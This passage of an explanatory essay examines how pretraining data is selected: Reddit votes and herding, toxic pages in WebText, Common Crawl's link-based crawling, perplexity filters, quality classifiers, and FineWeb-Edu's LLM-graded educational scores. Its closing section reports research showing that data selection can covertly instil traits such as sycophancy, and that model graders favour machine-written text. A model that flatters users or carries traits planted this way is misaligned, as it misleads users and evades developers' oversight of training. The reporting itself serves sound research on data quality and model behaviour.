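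A post's position in the list partly determines how many people see it. Glenski and colleagues found that their volunteers were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, and that interaction dropped sharply after the twenty-fifth, where Reddit's first page ends. Votes move a post up the list, so a post that gets early votes by luck can go on to get more. Posts can also be unlucky. According to Horne and Adalı, Gilbert showed in 2013 that Reddit users had overlooked about 52% of the most popular links the first time someone posted them.

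Seeing how others have voted may also change how people vote. This is hard to show from ordinary data because a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) addressed this problem by randomly assigning the first votes to comments on an undisclosed news site similar to Reddit over five months. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average.

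A false downvote attracted some further downvotes, but other users corrected it with upvotes, so it had no lasting effect on average. Upvoted comments might have gained extra votes because they attracted different readers, who vote more generously. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little evidence for this and concluded that some people had changed their opinion. He concludes that a high rating does not necessarily mean high quality.

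Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Every two minutes, their program picked the newest post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, the program recorded the post's score, and they subtracted their own vote. An upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5%. They attribute the gain mainly to visibility, because a higher score moves a post up the list.

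The results for Reddit comments were nearly the opposite of what Muchnik and colleagues had found. A single upvote did not significantly raise a comment's average score, while a single downvote cut it by 37%. The design of the sites may explain the difference. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so one downvote can hide a comment in a long thread. It also has few of the friendships that led people on the site Muchnik and colleagues studied to upvote comments that had been downvoted. The same vote can therefore mean different things on two similar sites, which matters to a developer who uses votes to select data.

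Herding matters most for posts that become very popular, so it is a concern for anyone who selects only high-scoring posts. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, one early upvote made a post 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Near WebText's cutoff of 3 karma, the point a vote adds to the score matters more than its influence on later voters. In the example with 50 viewers, one stray upvote raises the chance of reaching the cutoff from 26% to 63%, even if it influences no other voters.

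Luck unrelated to tone weakens a filter's effect on tone. If chance accounts for half of the variation in scores, the correlation between score and tone is about 30% lower than if scores reflected only voters' taste. But herding may vary by subject. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, false upvotes attracted more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. An early upvote may therefore raise the score of a political page more than that of a page about computers, though there is no sign that this favours one political side.

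### The news that wins votes

Selecting text by votes affects tone only if voters prefer some tones to others. The most direct evidence from Reddit comes from Horne and Adalı's study of news articles. They measured sentiment with word lists and small classifiers, counted words that express certainty, and compared posts in the top 10% by score with those in the bottom half. The popular news was more negative, more emotional overall and less subjective, and it expressed more certainty and focused more on the present. It was also longer, with more quotations and simpler words.

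This suggests that votes raise both feeling and expressed certainty. Both can occur with low subjectivity. For example, a plain report of a massacre contains many negative words and states most things flatly, but need not include the reporter's opinion. Part of the difference may therefore come from the subject of the news rather than from how people wrote about it. A model that learned from such text would not necessarily write more gloomily about gardening.

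The differences are probably small. Horne and Adalı reported their direction but not their size, and with tens of thousands of articles even a slight difference passes a significance test. They first thought they could predict the ranking of posts well from the text alone. They withdrew this result in an erratum after finding a bug in their code, but their comparison of popular and unpopular news still stands. In place of the withdrawn result, they trained a classifier to tell the top 5% of posts from the bottom 5%. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common group. When they included posts from the middle of the range, the signal was too weak for reasonable predictions.

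WebText's cutoff of 3 karma falls within that middle range, so a dataset that takes everything above it should show much less of this preference than one limited to the top posts. The result also may not hold for the rest of Reddit, where members of a subreddit about knitting or statistics may upvote quite different things than readers of world news do.

Other measures of popularity select somewhat different text. News with many comments was also more negative and more certain than news with few, but it was less emotional overall. On other platforms, Reis and colleagues found in 2015 that headlines with extreme sentiment, positive or negative, attracted more clicks, according to Horne and Adalı's review of earlier research. Keneshloo and colleagues found in 2016 that an article's neutrality helped predict its popularity at the *Washington Post*, but they did not report whether neutral articles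 were more or less popular. Both results concern readers who click on a newspaper's links, and applying them to Reddit's voters assumes that the two groups are similar.

### Toxic pages with enough votes

Selecting pages by upvotes still lets in some abusive text. Gehman and colleagues ran WebText and OpenWebText through Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They called a document toxic if the estimate was 50% or more. By this measure, 4.3% of WebText and 2.1% of OpenWebText were toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist for WebText.

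An earlier study had put abusive or toxic content online at between 0.1% and 3%, and Gehman and colleagues suggest that the two datasets reflect this natural rate. If so, the votes did little to remove toxic content. They did not measure the toxicity of links that scored below 3, which would be needed to confirm this. Perspective also tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. The researchers checked 100 documents from OpenWebText and agreed with the tool 88% of the time.

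The sources of the documents explain how such pages can pass. Using the records of where people had posted each link, Gehman and colleagues found that at least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, or 3%, came from links shared in subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined, meaning that it restricted access to them. WebText has no such records, but they could trace the documents that appear in both datasets. At least 40,000 pages in GPT-2's training data had been on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, a banned one. (The same page may have been on other subreddits too.)

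The karma rule counts all upvotes equally, so a racist article can qualify with two upvotes from other people, both of them racists. Votes measure approval within the community where someone posted the link, so a single cutoff for all of Reddit admits pages that meet very different standards. This probably makes the values in the dataset more varied than one judge's scores would, and it lets in some extreme ones.

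Votes were not a reliable check on accuracy either. At least 272,000 (12%) of the documents in both datasets came from news sites that outside raters rated as having low or mixed reliability. Less reliable sites also had a larger share of toxic documents. All of these counts are minimums because the subreddit records and news site ratings are incomplete.

### Links decide what the crawler fetches

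Few developers now build a whole dataset from votes, although upvoted pages still serve as examples of good text for classifiers. Nearly every dataset made from Common Crawl has already been filtered by popularity, because Common Crawl uses popularity to decide which pages to fetch.

Between 2013 and 2016, Common Crawl relied mostly on lists of addresses from other organisations, above all the search engine blekko. As these donations dried up, it needed its own way of finding good pages. In 2017 it began to rank websites by *harmonic centrality*, which Common Crawl defines for a site v as

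H(v) = Σ 1 / d(v, u),

where the sum runs over all other sites u, and d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A site one link away from 10 others and two links away from 100 more scores 10 + 50 = 60. If it were three links away from all 110, it would score about 37. Google's PageRank also considers how important the linking sites are. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality because spammers find it harder to manipulate, though it publishes both rankings.

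Sebastian Nagel, Common Crawl's crawl engineer, described how the crawler selects pages in a reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The database of known addresses limits how many each site can have, and sites with higher centrality get a higher limit. For every new crawl, the software takes each page's score and adds a little for each day since the last visit, with more for pages it has never fetched. It subtracts points for pages that were missing last time. It then drops pages below a threshold and again limits how many each site can contribute. Addresses enter the database partly at random, so the ranking influences the selection but doesn't fully determine it.

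The crawls leave out many sites. In its first ranking of this kind, Common Crawl (2017) counted 385 million hosts, or website addresses, but had visited only 17% of them in the three crawls on which it based the count. It had found the rest only through links. Links are a crude measure of esteem, since the count included purely technical ones, such as a page's link to the site that supplies its fonts.

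Popular sites may also appear more often in training data. Baack reports that about half of the addresses in each crawl were in an earlier one, and that sites with very high centrality, such as Wikipedia, are always included. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, describes a theory popular among marketing specialists that Common Crawl visits central sites more often, so language models are trained on more of their text. Common Crawl does visit central sites more often, but whether models are trained on more of their text depends on how developers process the crawls. Deduplication across all crawls would leave one copy of a page, however often Common Crawl had fetched it. FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page can appear many times in their dataset.

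Baack argues that centrality makes sites from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included, since fewer people link to them. This follows from the method, but Baack did not measure it. Whether centrality also favours a particular tone is an open question, and the answer is harder to predict. Every page on a site shares the site's centrality, so a furious diary on a large blogging platform benefits from the platform's links as much as a calm one does. The same diary on its author's own website might never enter the archive. Any shift in tone should therefore come mainly from differences between sites rather than between pages on the same site.

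Popular sites can also be largely or entirely missing from Common Crawl. Facebook is among the highest-ranked sites, but it blocks Common Crawl's crawler from most or all of its pages, as does the *New York Times*. Developers who start from the archive inherit these gaps along with its preference for well-linked sites. The retention rates of 1% to 4% for datasets such as DCLM-Baseline and CuraWeb cover only the filtering done after the crawl.

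## Likeness to a reference corpus: perplexity and trained classifiers

Nobody has voted on most web pages, and the number of links to a site is weak evidence of the quality of any one page on it. Developers who want to score every page therefore measure how closely its text resembles a reference corpus, using either perplexity or a trained classifier.

### The perplexity of two short sentences

Without logarithms, the formula for perplexity is

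(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to token t after the tokens before it. Suppose that a model trained on Wikipedia gives these probabilities (invented for illustration) to two sentences about the flood, and that each word is one token:

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The flood occurred in January | 0.1, 0.0005, 0.02, 0.3, 0.05 | 37 |
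| gutted about the kitchen tbh | 0.00001, 0.01, 0.2, 0.0005, 0.000001 | 2,512 |

The probabilities in the formulaic sentence multiply to 1.5 × 10^−8, and raising that to the power −1/5 gives a perplexity of 37. Those in the colloquial sentence multiply to 10^−17, which gives 2,512. Much of the difference comes from "tbh" (to be honest), without which the colloquial sentence would have a perplexity of 562. Changing "January" to "July" in the formulaic sentence would make it false but hardly affect its score.

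One model trained on English Wikipedia gives "I am very perplexed" a perplexity of 341 and "im hella trippin" a perplexity of 46,794.

### CCNet's head, middle and tail

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) applied this measure to Common Crawl in many languages. Its pipeline first removes repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text, and identifies each page's language. It then scores the page with a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from only the four before it. The model is fast enough to run on billions of pages, but it uses so little context that whether one paragraph follows from another has almost no effect on the score.

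The pipeline finally sorts each language's pages by perplexity into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. Wenzek and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia in 48 languages and set separate cutoffs for each language because scores were distributed very differently across languages. They suspect these differences came from the varying sizes of the Wikipedias rather than the quality of the web pages.

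The head contained journalism and other well-written text. In the tail were keyword lists, but also valid text whose vocabulary was far from Wikipedia's, such as blog comments that read like speech and forums with specialised jargon. Wenzek and colleagues chose not to delete anything based on the score, since some of the tail could be useful for particular purposes. Many later developers have used the same kind of score to discard pages.

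Their tests show why. They trained word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, on each part of the English text and tested them on analogies. Accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. They also trained BERT models on the head, whose web pages most resembled Wikipedia, and on Wikipedia itself, using roughly similar amounts of English text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the English model trained on the head scored 85.0% and the one trained on Wikipedia scored 82.8%.

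Low perplexity means that a text is predictable, which can be because it is clear or because it is formulaic. Clear prose uses common words in a normal order, but so do legal notices and pages that give a village's location and population. Removing repeated paragraphs gets rid of boilerplate that websites copy word for word, but it misses formulaic text in which the names and numbers change.

Advertisers also write in standard phrases. In *Rethinking KenLM*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained a perplexity model on research papers and synthetic textbooks and found that it let through an advert for online roulette. They explain that adverts are usually written politely. The model also let through a chatty passage in which a girl tells someone that he needn't have come because she has it all handled. A perplexity filter can therefore let through informal or emotional writing that uses ordinary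 words. For example, it might accept "I cried when the water came in", which contains no slang or jargon, but reject "gutted about the kitchen tbh".

### How a quality classifier works

In the comparison that the DataComp-LM project ran, the best classifier gave better models than perplexity did. Building one takes four steps:

1. A program turns each document into a list of numbers. GPT-3's developers used word counts. Nait Saada and colleagues used sBert, a neural network that represents a text's meaning with 384 numbers.
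2. The developers take examples from the reference corpus and from the raw web and fit a logistic regression that tells them apart. It gives each of the numbers v₁, v₂, … a weight and computes the score s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. They run the classifier on every page they might use.
4. They keep the pages with the highest scores, or sample pages with chances that depend on the score.

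The training labels come from each page's source, and nobody judges pages individually, so an excellent page from the crawl counts as a negative example and a poor Wikipedia article counts as a positive one.

Simple features are enough to tell reference text from general web text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a replica of GPT-3's filter that used only counts of words and short phrases. The replica distinguished books, Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages from Common Crawl with 91.7% accuracy.

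For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues trained fastText, a fast classifier that also works from words and short phrases, on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. Using pairs of words as well as single words in the classifier raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 40.0 to 41.0.

They also asked 16 AI students and professors to judge about 500 documents, with three judgements on each. Given one document that most judges approved of and one that most did not, both the best and the worst fastText filters scored the approved one higher about 73% of the time. A filter based on a language model's judgement did so about 82% of the time, yet it selected worse training text. High scores from these classifiers are therefore not a good guide to what people would call quality.

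### Upvotes in the reference corpus

A classifier can favor text that resembles popular pages if its reference corpus was selected by popularity. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter with WebText, its collection of pages linked on Reddit, along with Wikipedia and books as positive examples and unfiltered Common Crawl as negative ones. A page that had never been posted on Reddit could therefore get a high score if its text was similar to that of pages linked there.

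OpenAI also used WebText to set the filter's strictness, choosing α = 9 to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText. An expanded version of WebText went into the training mix too. It had about 4% of the available tokens but made up 22% of the mix, while the filtered Common Crawl made up 60%. Over four fifths of GPT-3's training text therefore came either from pages linked on Reddit or from pages chosen partly for resembling them.

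Other developers made similar choices:

- The developers of *The Pile* used only OpenWebText2, a replica of WebText, as positive examples for their Common Crawl text. They had tried the whole Pile as well, but found the resulting classifier insufficiently sensitive.
- As Lucy and colleagues record, the developers of LLaMA and RedPajama used a classifier based on Wikipedia's references. This is a link signal too, although it comes from Wikipedia's editors rather than from Reddit's members.
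- Li and colleagues tried Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and an approximation of GPT-3's mix, but chose a combination of 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, and questions and answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5).
- *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for phones and similar devices, lists both OpenHermes and ELI5 among its positive examples, alongside teaching materials and text that a language model had graded highly.

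For each ELI5 question with at least three comments, Li and colleagues used the answer with the most karma, provided it scored at least 5, and chose the longest if there was a tie. The votes may have had little influence on the classifier, however. The negative examples were ordinary web pages rather than unpopular ELI5 answers, so the classifier learned to distinguish ELI5 from the web, and votes only determined which answers represented ELI5. The same holds for WebText, since OpenAI did not train its classifier to distinguish links with 3 karma from links with 1. These filters probably favor the kind of page that people post on Reddit, or the way people answer questions there, more than what voters prefer.

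The synthetic half of DCLM-Baseline's reference text could matter more for tone. Language models wrote it as example answers for assistants, so the filter may favour web pages that already sound somewhat like an assistant. If so, a model trained on the filtered data learns during pretraining part of the manner that developers normally teach in post-training.

### Scores as a ratio

It is natural to assume that a quality classifier picks the pages most like the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues, in work from October 2025 that they revised in June 2026, show that this is only half right. Let p_HQ(x) be how common a document like x is in the reference corpus ("high quality"), and p_LQ(x) how common it is in the raw web ("low quality"). An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of examples gives the score

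s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)) = r / (1 + r), with r = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x).

The score rises with r, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by r. A page can score highly because the reference corpus has many pages like it or because the web has few.

Take two documents about floods. One is somebody's first-hand account, and the other explains, in the style of an exam answer, why rivers flood. Suppose documents of these kinds have the following frequencies:

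| | First-hand account | Exam-style explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Per 10,000 reference documents | 40 | 10 |
| Per 10,000 web pages | 80 | 1 |
| Ratio r | 0.5 | 10 |
| Score s | 0.33 | 0.91 |

Such accounts are four times as common as such explanations in the reference corpus, but they get a much lower score because they are even more common on the web. A filter that keeps pages with scores above 0.5 removes every account and keeps every explanation.

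A developer could imitate the reference corpus by sampling each page with probability proportional to r, a method called *importance sampling*. The 80 accounts would then count as 40 and the single explanation as 10, which restores the reference corpus's four-to-one mix. GPT-3's sampling rule lies in between. It would keep 1.0% of the accounts and 46% of the explanations, leaving about 1.8 accounts for every explanation, compared with 80 on the web.

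Perplexity under a reference model includes no such comparison with the web. Kim and colleagues added one by training a second, "bad" model on a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. They standardised both models' perplexities, then subtracted 0.3 times the "bad" model's from 0.7 times the "good" model's. A page gets a good score if the "good" model, trained on papers and textbooks, predicts it well and the "bad" model predicts it badly, so the score is roughly equivalent to the ratio r.

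They tested this on 211 million pages from FineWeb-Edu by measuring what share of the pages with high educational grades each method would retain if it kept 30% of all pages. The Wikipedia model retained 55%, the model of papers and textbooks 71%, and the combination 82%. The combined filter also removed the roulette advert and the chatty passage about the girl.

The filter was better at finding educational pages when its only bad examples were tweets than when they were hate speech and other toxic text. It retained 81% of the highly graded pages with tweets and 73% with toxic text. Kim and colleagues suggest that the toxic text was too unlike ordinary web pages to be useful. They did not train a language model on the selected text, so its effect on a model's performance or tone is unknown.

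### Strict filters move away from the reference corpus

If classifiers selected for likeness alone, stricter filtering should make the kept text more and more like the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters. They drew the web text from RedPajama-V2, an open dataset of 32 trillion tokens, and filtered it with several reference corpora:

- OpenOrca, which consists of instructions with answers from GPT models
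- KnowledgePile, which consists of documents rich in specialist knowledge
- OpenHermes and ELI5 together, as in DCLM-Baseline
- OpenWebMath, which consists of mathematical web pages
- the questions of ARC-Easy, a school science test

For each corpus, they trained models on the top fraction k of the web text, varying k and always using enough text to avoid repetition. Then they measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the reference corpus, meaning how badly it predicted that text.

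Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but with every reference corpus except ARC-Easy, the loss first fell and then rose as k shrank. The loss was often lowest with a mild filter. When OpenOrca or KnowledgePile was the reference corpus, models trained with the strictest filters predicted that corpus worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

For an ideal model, the loss has a direct interpretation:

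loss on the reference = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ kept text).

H is the entropy of the reference corpus, which does not depend on the filter. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the kept text's distribution is from the reference corpus's. A rising loss therefore means the filtered text is becoming less like the corpus the classifier was trained to recognise.

Some of the rise could come from the limits of 350-million-parameter models. But Nait Saada and colleagues also trained models of this size on text chosen by importance sampling, which tries to reproduce the reference corpus's mix, and these models predicted the corpus well. The selection is therefore the more likely cause. With OpenOrca as the reference corpus, importance sampling still gave lower accuracy on ARC-Easy than the classifier did. Matching the corpus more closely improved accuracy when the corpus was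 ARC-Easy itself.

To find out where the loss rose, they divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the lowest, which contains the documents most like ordinary web pages. A strict filter therefore underrepresents part of its own reference corpus, as the ratio predicts.

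This neglect can be useful. When Nait Saada and colleagues further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile, it improved on ARC-Easy, while the same amount of text from the whole corpus did not help. They conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text. They add that reference documents that resemble the web are probably lower quality, since so much of the web is noise. This is plausible if quality means usefulness for a science test, but it doesn't follow that those documents are worse examples of how people write.

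The same effect may help explain why performance fell in Gao's experiment when the filter became too strict. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, attributes the drop to the filter's score being a poor proxy for quality. A more specific possibility, based on the ratio, is that a strict filter also removes the more ordinary kinds of good text.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether developers would do better to train on the reference corpus itself if they had enough of it. They selected the top 20% of their web text by likeness to OpenOrca and treated this as a very large reference corpus. They then trained a classifier on it and selected the top 1% of the result. A model trained on the large corpus got 50.1% on the test, and one trained on the filtered text got 53.8%. They take this as evidence that filtering can beat collecting more high-quality text.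 But their large corpus was itself filtered web text, so the comparison is partly between a loose filter and a strict one. It is weaker evidence of how filtered web text would compare with an equally large collection of carefully edited writing.

### A classifier that favoured short pages

A classifier can use any difference between its two sets of examples, including those unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than the typical page in RedPajama-V2, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca classifier gave short pages higher scores. A developer who looked only at benchmark results might have missed this bias, since stricter filtering with this classifier improved accuracy.

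They first tried to correct the problem by training the classifier only on OpenOrca texts above a minimum length, but it still favored short pages. The bias disappeared only when they used web pages as short as OpenOrca's texts as the negative examples. The classifier trained on KnowledgePile had no such bias, so the problem came from this pair of datasets rather than from the method.

The length bias was easy to find because length is easy to measure, but other unwanted preferences may be harder to detect. When Nait Saada and colleagues used a benchmark's questions as the reference corpus, the highest-scoring pages were often not the ones closest to the benchmark in sBert's representation. They also found that no reference corpus was best for every task, and that the lowest-scoring tenth of pages differed considerably from one classifier to another. The pages a filter removes therefore depend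 a good deal on which reference corpus its developers chose.

### What the ratio implies for tone

None of these experiments measured tone, so we have to infer the classifier's effect on tone from the ratio r. Suppose that 30% of the documents in a reference corpus describe the writer's feelings, and that 60% of raw web pages do. If the classifier detects this trait and it is independent of the page's other traits, r is multiplied by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for pages that describe the writer's feelings and by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for pages that don't. A page that describes feelings then needs a factor 3.5 times as large from its other traits to get the same score as a page that doesn't, even though 30% of the reference documents describe feelings too.

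Adding a few warm or personal documents to a reference corpus would therefore not be enough to protect such writing. A feature that is more common on the web than in the reference corpus lowers a page's score, even if the corpus contains it. For example, people on ELI5 often joke and write in the first person, but if they do so less than people on the rest of the web, a filter trained on ELI5 will still lower a page's score for both.

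A reference-based filter can also favour emotional text. GPT-3's reference corpus included books, and if many of these were novels, grief and rage may have been more common in it than on the average web page, since many web pages are product descriptions. A classifier would then have given higher scores to text that used words about grief. Whether a filter favours a trait depends on how often the trait occurs in the reference corpus compared with the negative examples, which a developer could measure before filtering.

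A classifier's scores depend on its negative examples as well as its reference corpus. When the negative examples are raw web text, they include a lot of advertising, which often uses words such as "love" and "amazing". A classifier that works from word counts may learn to treat enthusiasm as a sign of advertising and give sincere enthusiasm lower scores too. Cleaner negative examples would reduce this problem but might create another, because with less junk among them, the classifier has to rely more on differences in subject and style between two sets of readable text. Li and colleagues took their negative examples from an earlier version of their own filtered web text, made with an extraction program that removes boilerplate more aggressively than the one they used later. They suspect that this may have helped, because a classifier might otherwise rely on boilerplate instead of a page's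 main content.

The correction that worked for length might also work for tone. If developers chose negative examples with the same share of emotional documents as the reference corpus, emotion by itself would no longer help the classifier tell the two sets apart, and its factor in the ratio would be 1. Developers would also need to match related traits, such as the use of "I", or the classifier could still penalise emotion indirectly.

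## Educational value as graded by a language model

A filter that uses a language model's grades needs a written description of a good page but no reference corpus. The filter can come to favour a certain tone because of how the description is worded, how the large model tends to grade, or how the small model trained to imitate those grades departs from them.

### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 random FineWeb pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. According to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's online account of the project, they also tried two Mixtral models and a combination of all three models' scores, but Llama 3 alone gave the most reliable results.

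The developers trained the small classifier on 410,000 of the grades. As in some reference-based filters, an embedding model turns each page into numbers that represent its meaning. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, and training adjusted only the weights and the constant. The developers rounded each score to a whole number and kept the page if the result was at least 3, so a raw score just over 2.5 was enough.

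In a test on the remaining 50,000 pages, the classifier's F1 score was 82%. F1 combines the share of the classifier's chosen pages that Llama also chose with the share of Llama's chosen pages that the classifier found. If the two shares were equal, Llama would have rejected nearly one in five of the pages the classifier passed.

The developers chose the threshold by comparing models trained on data filtered at different thresholds. Stricter thresholds improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. The developers also released a version with a threshold of 2, which holds 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion.

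### What earns a point

The prompt tells Llama to add up points, each with its own conditions:

| Point | Content | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on educational topics, even among adverts | No condition |
| 2 | Some material pertinent to education, perhaps superficial | May be disorganised and incoherent |
| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula | Coherent, perhaps like a textbook's introduction or a basic tutorial |
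| 4 | Substantial material for pupils up to grade school, perhaps with exercises | Clear, consistent and focused, like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant information |
| 5 | Thorough insights, perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school | Detailed reasoning in an easy style, with nothing non-educational or complex |

The conditions on how a page is written begin at the third point, which a page needs to pass, so one that covers the curriculum but rambles may fail. A coherent page can still express feeling, as a letter of condolence can. The comparison with textbooks is more restrictive because it specifies a register, and textbook writers rarely mention how they feel. In the flood post from the first section, the sentence about still feeling sick when it rains meets none of the conditions, and Llama might count it as irrelevant information.

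The prompt doesn't mention feeling, certainty or political opinion, so any effect on them is indirect. It also doesn't mention accuracy, so a well-organised page that explains tides incorrectly could get full marks unless Llama detected the error and lowered the score.

Penedo and colleagues focused the prompt on school-level material to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. Developers can therefore steer this kind of filter by rewording the prompt, if they know which bias they want to counter.

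### The developers' own checks for bias

Penedo and colleagues compared the topics of 50,000 pages from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu. The filter raised the share of pages about education and about history, culture and politics, and lowered the share about business, entertainment, travel and real estate.

They also looked at which words occur in the same documents as terms for gender, religion and age. In FineWeb, "woman" is associated with words like "love", "dating" and "family". In FineWeb-Edu, it is associated with "pregnancy", "cancer" and "mother", while "man" is slightly associated with "war", "great" and "king". The filter seems to have replaced associations typical of dating sites with ones typical of health leaflets and history books. They considered the biases in both datasets fairly weak.

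Their most informative check for tone compared how well models trained on each dataset predict other kinds of text:

| Text | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in the "white" subset | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in the African American subset | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu is better at predicting research papers and much worse at predicting casual writing. Filtering therefore affected the model as well as the text, which is relevant to the premise that models reproduce the data developers give them. Penedo and colleagues did not measure whether the model writes more calmly or with more certainty.

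### The same facts in Wikipedia style

None of these checks can separate style from subject, because educational pages differ from other pages in both. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tried to change only the style by having Qwen 2.5 72B, another large language model, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

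They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia. They counted a page as newly admitted if the original scored 2 or less and the rewritten version scored at least 3.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
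| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract instead gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu.) These percentages are substantial because FineWeb-Edu contains only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If a similar share of pages normally passes, rewriting the whole web in this style would increase the number that pass by roughly two thirds.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and rewriting raised the average score in every one. One example is an enthusiastic review of tea with chocolate chips. The rewritten version reports in the third person what "a user" thought of the tea, and its score rises from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a passing score. The review lost its writer's voice but kept almost all of its information. A classroom activity about binary code, which already scored 4.17, did not score higher after rewriting.

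This is good evidence that the score depends on how a page is written as well as on its subject. It is less clear which feature of the writing matters, because the rewriting also added headings and tidied the layout. Since Qwen wrote all the new versions, the classifiers may also have been responding to prose by a language model rather than to Wikipedia's style. Having Qwen rewrite the same pages as chatty blog posts would help separate these explanations.

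Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, similarly could not tell whether classifiers trained on reference texts had learned to detect meaning or only formatting that the reference texts shared. They used a classifier trained only on Nordic languages to select French web pages, and a model trained on those pages had higher average accuracy than one trained on pages selected by a French classifier.

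Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three master's students each grade the same 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The pages were chosen from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may differ for ordinary pages. A uniform gap would do little harm, since a developer could correct it by raising the threshold. The gap would affect tone only if it were larger for some styles than for others, which an average can't show.

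### Whether graders pass on their taste

Developers sometimes use one generation of models to choose training text for the next. Meta, in a statement that Hugging Face quotes, said it had used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) adds that these classifiers learned from scores by the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Llama 3 in turn graded the pages for FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face used to train its SmolLM2 models. A taste for a certain way of writing might have passed from Llama 2 to SmolLM2 by this route. For that to happen, five things must be true:

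1. The grader prefers some ways of writing for reasons that its prompt does not give.
2. The small classifier learns this preference along with the intended grades.
3. The filter therefore selects more text of the preferred kind.
4. A model trained on that text comes to write in the same way.
5. The new model also prefers such text when it grades pages.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) provides direct evidence that language models can be biased graders. Two Llama models compared summaries and strongly favoured those written by language models over those written by people. Fine-tuning reduced this bias, and fine-tuning on human writing generally reduced it most. However, the models were only comparing summaries, and a prompt with detailed criteria may reduce such a bias.

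The rewriting experiment shows that the small classifiers respond to style, but they may not have learned this from the large models' grades. The cause could be the embedding model that all three classifiers share, or the prompt's references to textbooks. Researchers could test this by having Llama itself grade both versions of each page.

A preference for machine-written prose would matter more now that so much of it is online. Hugging Face counted expressions that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", and found that they had become much more common in recent web crawls. It did not report whether the FineWeb-Edu filter keeps pages with these expressions at a higher rate than other pages.

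The closest evidence that data selection can pass on a trait comes from post-training. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a way to select pairs of better and worse answers from an existing preference dataset so that models trained on them take on a particular trait. The trait can be a persona, or even replying in a language that the selected pairs don't contain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The researchers used a one-billion-parameter model to score 740,000 pairs and selected 25,000 of them. All the models trained on this subset became more sycophantic than models trained on a random subset.

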